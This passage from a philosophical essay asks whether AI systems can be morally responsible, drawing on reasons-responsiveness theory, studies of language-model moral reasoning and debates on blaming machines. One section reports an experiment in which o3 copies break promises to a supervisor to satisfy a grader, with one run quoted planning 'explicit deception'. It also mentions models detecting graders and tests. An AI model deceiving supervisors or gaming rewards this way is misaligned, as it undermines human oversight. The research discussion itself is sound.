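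Model A's total can still hide a weakness with one kind of reason, as Nadia's did. Suppose the 200 cases include 50 for each of four kinds of reason, and Model A changes its verdict in 49 cases about promises, 48 about injury, 48 about property and 23 about humiliation. It then responds to humiliation, but unreliably. Todd and Tognazzini require receptivity to the actual reason, and 23 successes would be enough to meet that requirement. If responsibility comes in degrees, as Coates and Swenson think, Model A could be less responsible for humiliating somebody than for breaking a promise.

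Few published studies come close to this design. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 66 used a fixed set of cases. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Nearly all described their cases in a way that pointed to the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

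Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured how much this help matters. Six models and some members of the public answered questions about twelve published cases, which asked them to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without seeing who or what had written them. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any question, and several did better.

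In a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. 586 people compared the answers, some of which came from professional philosophers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the questions.

The reversal was real but fairly small. Kilov and colleagues report a score β for each model, and the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−β)). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β fell from 0.14 to −0.35 on the question about relevant features, so that chance fell from about 53% to 41%. The researchers had chosen the best human answer for each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. But the judges may have been reacting to style as well as substance.

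Newer models seem better at identifying what matters in a dilemma than such scores suggest. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined a test in which models wrote essays about dilemmas and an AI judge marked them against philosophers' checklists. Lazar also worked on the two more pessimistic papers. In the new study, the models wrote their own checklists, as the philosophers had. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists of three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the philosophers' content, although the same models' essays had scored only about 70%. The essay scores were low partly because many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. When Zhu and Lazar had AI models reword 44% of the criteria, the average essay score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

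Receptivity requires an agent to recognise when a reason is *sufficient*, as well as which considerations are relevant. Models seem less steady at judging sufficiency. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes tests that put irrelevant text before a moral question. According to Zhu and Lazar, such emotional distraction could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". By contrast, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that irrelevant noise changed how many moral features eight models listed, but not the moral content of their lists.

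These studies used different models and methods, so we can't simply combine their results, but together they suggest that models identify moral considerations more reliably than they weigh them. Irrelevant factors, such as a bad smell in the room, also shift people's moral verdicts, and we don't usually conclude that those people can't recognise reasons. Whether a model is responsive to reasons depends on whether relevant changes affect its verdicts much more than irrelevant ones do. For most current models, nobody has published that comparison across a wide range of reasons.

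### Whether a model acts on the reasons it gives

To test reactivity, researchers can ask a model what someone should do in a certain situation, then put the model in that situation with tools that let it act. If it does what it said was right, they can remove the reason it gave and see whether it still acts the same way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some of the 13 models it examined gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. Almost all the models used the language of high moral principle, regardless of their size or the dilemma, so the quality of a justification is weak evidence of what a model will do.

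Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do what their users and developers want or what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores them in training. Both usually favour the same behaviour, so the researchers gave models false beliefs about how the two conflicted. They wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and other documents, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other described the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

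Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The experiment used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training, with about 300 attempts in each condition.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
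|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which models could falsify official reports, produced a similar pattern, as did harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Training made much less difference when the researchers tested conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. To check the method, they also trained three versions of another model to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

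The late version of o3 is like Alice, who kept her promise to Mr Paley only while her neighbours might find out. The model could keep its promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That is good evidence of weak reactivity, at least to what gets rewarded. But it doesn't show that the model could have kept its promise because it had promised, unless reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that an agent that can react to one reason can react to any.

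In one run, which the researchers singled out as striking, the model recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then decided to use the forbidden tool anyway and called its plan "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor". If this text reflects what produced the action, the model had classified the act as deception and did it regardless, much like the indifferent person who notices a danger and keeps quiet.

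The two copies had different training, so someone could object that they have different mechanisms and that we can learn nothing about either by comparing them. If the documents changed only what the copies believed about the grader, this would be like telling Ruth a different price for her concert ticket. But the early version broke fewer promises in *both* conditions than it had before seeing any documents, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest in general. The difference between the conditions is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

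### What a good score can hide

Language models have been trained on most of the moral dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the commentary, so a correct verdict may be memorised. This isn't a defect in itself, since people learn from familiar cases too, but a memorised answer tends to stay the same when the facts change. The *Nature* roadmap therefore calls for cases that no model has been trained on. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers can also take a famous dilemma and reverse the fact it depends on.

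A model's stated reasons may also have had no effect on its answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that the roadmap calls the general difficulty the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. None of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues checked whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. The check is simple in principle. If a model says that someone must report a loose handrail because a stranger could fall, a tester can tell it that the staircase has been bricked up. If the model still gives the same verdict with the same confidence, the danger of a fall probably didn't produce that verdict.

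Reasons can also influence a model without appearing in the text. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model realises it is being tested. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It chose what users wanted, explaining that graders would reward this. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. Both answers look like loyalty to users but are not evidence of it. The researchers therefore instilled the false beliefs through training instead of stating them in the question. Blair's experiment with psychopaths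 had a similar problem, because the men may have been trying to convince the staff that they had reformed.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues on more general grounds that good behaviour under training conditions doesn't guarantee the same under new ones, and that the gap grows as systems become more capable. Fischer and Ravizza's test must therefore include scenarios in which the model has no sign that anyone is watching. Such scenarios become harder to write as models get better at spotting tests.

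### The verdict on the task-only assistant

Companies are already considering AI systems with unusual motives. Microsoft has published a draft code for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the article appeared.

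A model trained on such a code might have no desire to keep running, or it might have a weak one and a stronger disposition to obey. It would behave the same way in either case when somebody switched it off. The difference hardly matters for responsibility, because neither attitude to shutdown prevents the model from recognizing why someone should report a loose handrail. The rule about failing at tasks could matter more. A model that is allowed to message only the accounts department might recognize a sufficient reason to warn the caretaker and never do it.

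Suppose the task-only assistant is processing invoices for a property company. One invoice comes with a photograph of a public staircase, and the assistant records in its working notes that the handrail is loose and somebody could fall. Its rules permit messages to the caretaker but don't mention hazards. The assistant files the invoice without messaging the caretaker, and a stranger later falls on the stairs.

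| Step of the test | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the mechanism | Roughly possible | We can keep the trained model and its basic desire fixed and vary the facts, requests and rules it meets |
| Recognise reasons in an orderly pattern | Probably met | Recent models list relevant considerations well, though irrelevant details can sway their verdicts |
| Recognise some moral reasons | Unknown | It may treat the danger as a reason, or only predict that people would call it one |
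| React to at least one sufficient reason | Met | It would have reported the rail if a manager had asked |
| React to the danger itself | Not met, unless a judgement can create a new desire | Nothing in its work or its rules depends on the stranger's safety |
| Own the mechanism | Unknown | It must see itself as the source of what it does, and as a fair target of blame or gratitude, on good evidence |

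Whether the assistant passes the moral part of receptivity depends partly on which view of reasons is correct. If Williams is right, it fails, unless some moral consideration connects with its work. If moral reasons hold for everyone, the result depends on whether the assistant can judge the danger for itself, as the woman on the panel did, and do the same for dangers unlike any in its training. Researchers could test this with new cases, but they would also need a way to rule out that the assistant was merely repeating a reliable source.

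Fischer and Ravizza don't require the assistant to react to the danger itself, but its failure to do so follows almost directly from its description. If it reported the rail when no rule required it and doing so served no part of its work, that would be evidence that it had some further desire, perhaps a slight concern for other people, and so wasn't a task-only assistant. Anyone who thinks, as Wolf does, that fair blame requires the ability to act on moral reasons should therefore excuse the assistant, unless its own judgement could give it the desire it lacks.

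Ownership is the least certain step, and it has little to do with the missing desires. The assistant must understand that it was the one that filed the invoice and said nothing, which requires the kind of first-person thought that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe. It also needs evidence that its choices make a difference. If it begins every job with no record of earlier ones, it never finds out that anyone fell. An assistant that kept records and received accident reports would have a much better claim to own its mechanism.

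On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the assistant is responsible for keeping quiet if it gives the danger some weight as a reason and owns the mechanism that produces its behavior. Its lack of concern for the stranger would not excuse it, just as it doesn't excuse the indifferent person. The assistant isn't responsible if it only predicts what people call wrong or doesn't own its mechanism. Published experiments haven't shown that any existing model meets either condition for responsibility.

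## Whether blame fits an agent that does not mind being blamed

Suppose new tests show that the task-only assistant does treat the danger to a stranger as a reason, and that it owns the mechanism that produces its actions. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it is then responsible for filing the invoice without telling anyone about the loose handrail. But it does not fear punishment, want approval or want to survive. If the injured stranger sent it an angry letter, it would read it accurately and go on to the next invoice. What would holding it responsible amount to?

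It helps to ask separately whether an agent deserves blame, whether it can understand the complaint, and whether sanctions would change what it does. Suppose Alice and Dermot, from the story of the promise, both let Mr Paley down, Alice for $400 and Dermot because he carelessly accepted a friend's bad argument. Suppose also that neither punishment nor disapproval bothers Dermot, who wants only to do what is right.

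| Agent | Deserves blame? | Can blame reach it? | Would sanctions change what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she expected to be caught |
| Dermot | Yes | Yes | No |
| A woman who carelessly shoots a bystander and then dies | Yes | No | No |
| A dog that bites a postman | No | No | Yes |

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses Stephen Kershnar's argument about a woman who uses violence to defend other people when she is about to die of natural causes. Nobody will be able to hold her to account for a mistake, but she could still deserve blame for one.

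### Blame as a demand

Gary Watson thinks of blame as a form of address. When Mr Paley resents Dermot, he is in effect demanding that Dermot show him some regard, and a demand makes sense only if the person it is addressed to can understand it. This explains why people don't resent a toddler who hits them. The toddler may hate being scolded, but he can't understand what he owed them.

Dermot is the reverse. On Saturday night Mr Paley phones, tells him that the friend's argument was nonsense, and says that he has spent the day alone with his boxes. Dermot isn't bothered by the anger or the blame, but he sees that he was wrong and minds having done wrong. He apologises and comes round on Sunday to carry the boxes.

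The indifferent woman on the panel minds neither, but she still understands the demand. She could explain to the injured stranger why he is right to be angry, and then keep quiet again the next time. So understanding blame doesn't seem to require minding it. Her indifference doesn't make the stranger's demand any less a demand, just as a creditor's demand for repayment is still a demand when the debtor is shameless.

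Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, gives minding blame a larger role. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move, but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. He already knew he was breaking a promise, so he doesn't learn of the reason he ignored from his friend's resentment. Gogoshin thinks the resentment conditions him to behave differently later because it is painful. If blame worked only in this way, it would have no effect on Dermot. But Gogoshin accepts that resentment can also make a wrongdoer aware of new obligations, such as the obligation to apologise, and Dermot can act on those. Blame can also inform wrongdoers who don't know they have done wrong, and Dermot thought he was in the right until Mr Paley rang.

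*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) sets a stricter condition. It holds that there is no point in calling agents responsible if other people's reactions can't affect them physically or mentally. The chapter therefore considers it absurd to hold present machines responsible, but leaves open whether later machines might feel pain, since a scientist might one day replace a person's nerve cells, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. But Mr Paley's call affected Dermot by changing his mind, without causing him any discomfort, so there was a point in blaming him.

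### Robert Sparrow's argument from punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes suffering essential to responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the aircraft's limitations, and they couldn't control what it learned from experience. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. That leaves the aircraft, and Sparrow's argument about it runs roughly as follows:

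1. To hold an agent responsible is to treat it as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. An agent can be an appropriate target of punishment only if it is possible to punish it.
3. Nothing counts as punishing an agent unless the agent can suffer, in a way that other people find morally compelling.
4. No machine will be able to suffer in this way in the foreseeable future.
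5. So no machine will be responsible for what it does in the foreseeable future.

Sparrow accepts that we could dock a machine's wages, restrain it or destroy it, and that this might satisfy a desire for revenge. But he doubts that any of this would be punishment, because we wouldn't feel we had seriously wronged the machine if we later found out it was innocent.

The first step moves too quickly from blame to punishment. People blame friends for forgetting a birthday without thinking they should be punished. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also suggests that understanding matters in its own right. Children can suffer, yet he thinks they are not fit targets of punishment because they don't fully understand the moral side of what they do. Suffering may still be necessary too.

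The Gradient's article replies to Sparrow by describing a robot with "machine guilt", a painless state that represents the robot as having done wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its view of similar acts. The article argues that such a robot could deserve blame because it could acknowledge its fault and tell people what it was changing. It concedes that if the robot couldn't be harmed, nothing we did to it would strictly be punishment. But disabling it to express condemnation could serve many of the same purposes, such as teaching it and others not to repeat the act. A retributivist will object that this omits the main purpose of punishment, which is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. Even if that is correct, it shows only that the robot would escape part of what a human wrongdoer would get, not that it was blameless.

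Machine guilt resembles what Dermot has. The task-only assistant may lack it, because nothing in its work depends on the stranger's safety. It could record its wrongdoing and still have no motive to act differently next time, unless somebody changed its rules. The article's reply therefore works better for a machine with some moral desire than for the task-only assistant.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also replies to Sparrow, and notes that courts fine companies although a company is unlikely to respond to a fine as a person would. The comparison is imperfect because a company's owners do mind losing money. As Gogoshin explains, Tigard's main strategy is to extend Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility to machines, so that a system without regard for others might still be answerable for its judgements. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether such a system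 is accountable.

Other philosophers begin with the practice of holding one another responsible. In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi argues that a being is a moral agent because it takes part in such a practice, and supports the claim with research on how dogs and their relatives play. Behdadi's thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, extends this approach to AI. An assistant that answered complaints with explanations, apologies and repairs would be taking part to some extent, whatever it felt. Critics of Strawson objected that if taking part were enough, a community could make almost anything responsible by including it. The thesis avoids this objection by requiring competence to take part. That competence still has to be defined, and the ability to recognise moral reasons is an obvious candidate.

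### When one threat stops working

The man with no wish to survive would not care if somebody threatened to execute him, but he would still care about a fine or his friends' disappointment. His indifference to death is no reason to stop resenting him for keeping quiet about the handrail.

Suppose he then loses interest in money, in his freedom and finally in his reputation. If responsibility required at least one sanction to work on him, he would stop being responsible when he stopped caring about his reputation, although he would see the danger to strangers as clearly as before and might still report a loose rail because of it. His responsibility would also depend on the local law, which is hard to believe. While he still cared about money, he would be responsible in a country that fined people for negligence but not in one where the only penalty was death.

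Fischer and Ravizza's test doesn't require sanctions to work on an agent who doesn't mind being blamed, since a friend's request could move him just as well. If no reason would move him, he would fail the test because he wasn't reactive to reasons, not because nobody could punish him. Their fair-target condition doesn't require him to mind blame either, just as a driver can accept that a parking fine is fair and pay it without caring.

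### What blaming a machine could achieve

Even if an agent deserves blame, blaming it might serve no purpose. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) set aside whether AI systems are blameworthy and ask whether blaming them would serve the purposes that blame serves among people. They assume only that a system has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety.

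| Purpose of blame | Would blaming the car serve it? |
|---|---|
| Giving wrongdoers what they deserve | Probably not, since blame doesn't seem to harm the car |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, if the car can learn from blame or its engineers respond by reprogramming it |
| Starting a conversation about the wrong | Yes, at least among people, who also discuss what dead slaveholders did |
| Protesting | Yes, because pedestrians can stand up for their own safety |
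| Signalling one's values | Yes, because bystanders learn that the speaker cares about pedestrians |
| Managing a relationship | Yes, because the owner can stop relying on the car |

Altehenger and Menges conclude that there is some reason to blame such systems, though other considerations may outweigh it. Of the purposes of blame, only making the guilty suffer clearly requires the car to mind being blamed, and they doubt that such suffering is valuable anyway.

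Several of these purposes don't require the car to understand anything either. After a bridge collapses, people could show that they care about safety by cursing the bridge. So the argument gives us a reason to direct blame at machines without showing that they deserve it. Altehenger and Menges recognise this difference, but add that the usual objection to blaming the blameless is that it harms them unfairly, which doesn't apply if blame does no harm. In other work, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can be blameworthy because their actions can show a quality of will.

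Blame or penalties may also fail to change a machine's behaviour as intended. The promises of the late version of OpenAI's o3 model depended on what it thought its grader rewarded, and penalties for lying could teach such a system only to avoid the penalties. Tigard adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed people in general intelligence.

### What people want to do to machines

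Many people want to punish machines without expecting it to do much good. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents. Each read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human being, and rated the agent on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The averages were as follows:

| | AI program or robot | Human being |
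|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Before reading the story, participants who were going to judge a machine said what they thought punishing one would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that it would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89), but thought the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They were also against letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine couldn't pay a fine.

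Respondents who expected punishment to deter machines wanted more of it (correlation 0.34). Believing that the machine could reform made no difference (−0.02), so people don't seem to have wanted punishment as a way to retrain it. Lima and colleagues found the same pattern in a demographically representative sample of 244 people. But both groups answered before most people had talked to a chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since.

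*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a review of such research, suggests that people's impulses may conflict with their considered views. It also reports a finding that suggests people see destroying a self-driving vehicle as the counterpart of punishing a person or company.

In an experiment that The Gradient describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which people had to find seven items. Everyone found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five, and many argued with it. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none thought a vending machine could be accountable. An experimenter was secretly controlling Robovie, so they were annoyed with the wrong agent. The experiment shows that people readily blame a machine that talks, but it doesn't show whether such a machine deserves blame.

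### Decisions that call for more than a moral agent

An agent can be responsible for its decisions and still be the wrong one to make them. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines AI systems that are moral agents but have no conscious experience. Semler argues that for some decisions we should prefer a human being to such a system, even if both are equally good at the job.

*On Artificial Moral Agency*, a 2025 thesis, compares two cases. In the first, a mechanic must decide whether to move Mel up the queue because Mel's cat is ill. In the second, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier called Eleanor on a mission that might kill her. An artificial mechanic seems acceptable if it weighs everyone's claims properly, but an artificial commander seems worse even if it weighs them equally well.

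Semler traces this to two differences. The first is that Eleanor can't wrong the artificial commander, although it can wrong her. Here Semler assumes that only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake, which some philosophers deny. The second is that the commander can't feel guilt or regret, although it can know that Eleanor's death would be terrible. These differences limit the relationship it can have with her and affect the parts of holding someone responsible that involve feeling.

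Semler's argument is about feeling, not the desire to survive. The man with no wish to survive would feel guilty if he sent Eleanor to her death without good reason, so the argument gives no reason to bar him from making the decision. It does give some reason to bar the indifferent woman, although she is human. But being the wrong person to make a decision doesn't make anyone less responsible for it. A surgeon who insists on operating on her own child is responsible for her mistakes even if a colleague should have operated instead.

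### Whether blaming a machine excuses its makers

Some people resist blaming machines because they fear that the machines' makers will then escape blame. This fear assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Sparrow's argument partly relies on the same assumption. He compares the makers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their adult children do.

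In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reply that people can be responsible indirectly. A drunk man may lack control over what he does, but he had control when he started drinking. Similarly, a manager may be unable to control an AI system once it is running, but she could have tested it first or decided not to use it. If no one was at fault at any stage, the harm was an accident. People can also blame the machine if it is a moral agent.

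One person's responsibility for a harm need not reduce another's. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized and nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* recounts that a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and that somebody else had failed to check them. The man who failed to check is still just as much at fault, even though the other man was asleep, because the check was meant to catch that sort of mistake.

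People may think of blame as something to share out because compensation is. If the stranger who fell on the stairs is owed $90,000 and the property company pays $60,000, its software supplier owes at most $30,000. But if both companies knew that the assistant ignored hazards, the property company is to blame for using it anyway, and the supplier for selling it. Neither would be less to blame if the assistant were responsible too.

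The assistant's abilities may still affect how much blame its makers deserve. If it had reported hundreds of hazards unprompted, the company could reasonably have trusted it to report the handrail. The company would then deserve less blame, but only because it had good evidence that the assistant was reliable, not because the assistant had taken on some of the company's guilt.

Another practical worry is that blaming a machine will distract people from the real culprit. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is sometimes a reason to blame only the designer or the company. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, people who judged machines also held the makers and other people involved responsible and thought they deserved punishment. But participants rated each party separately, so the survey did not test whom people blame when they have to choose, as a newspaper does when it has room for only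 one headline. A company facing a lawsuit would probably prefer that the coverage focus on its software.
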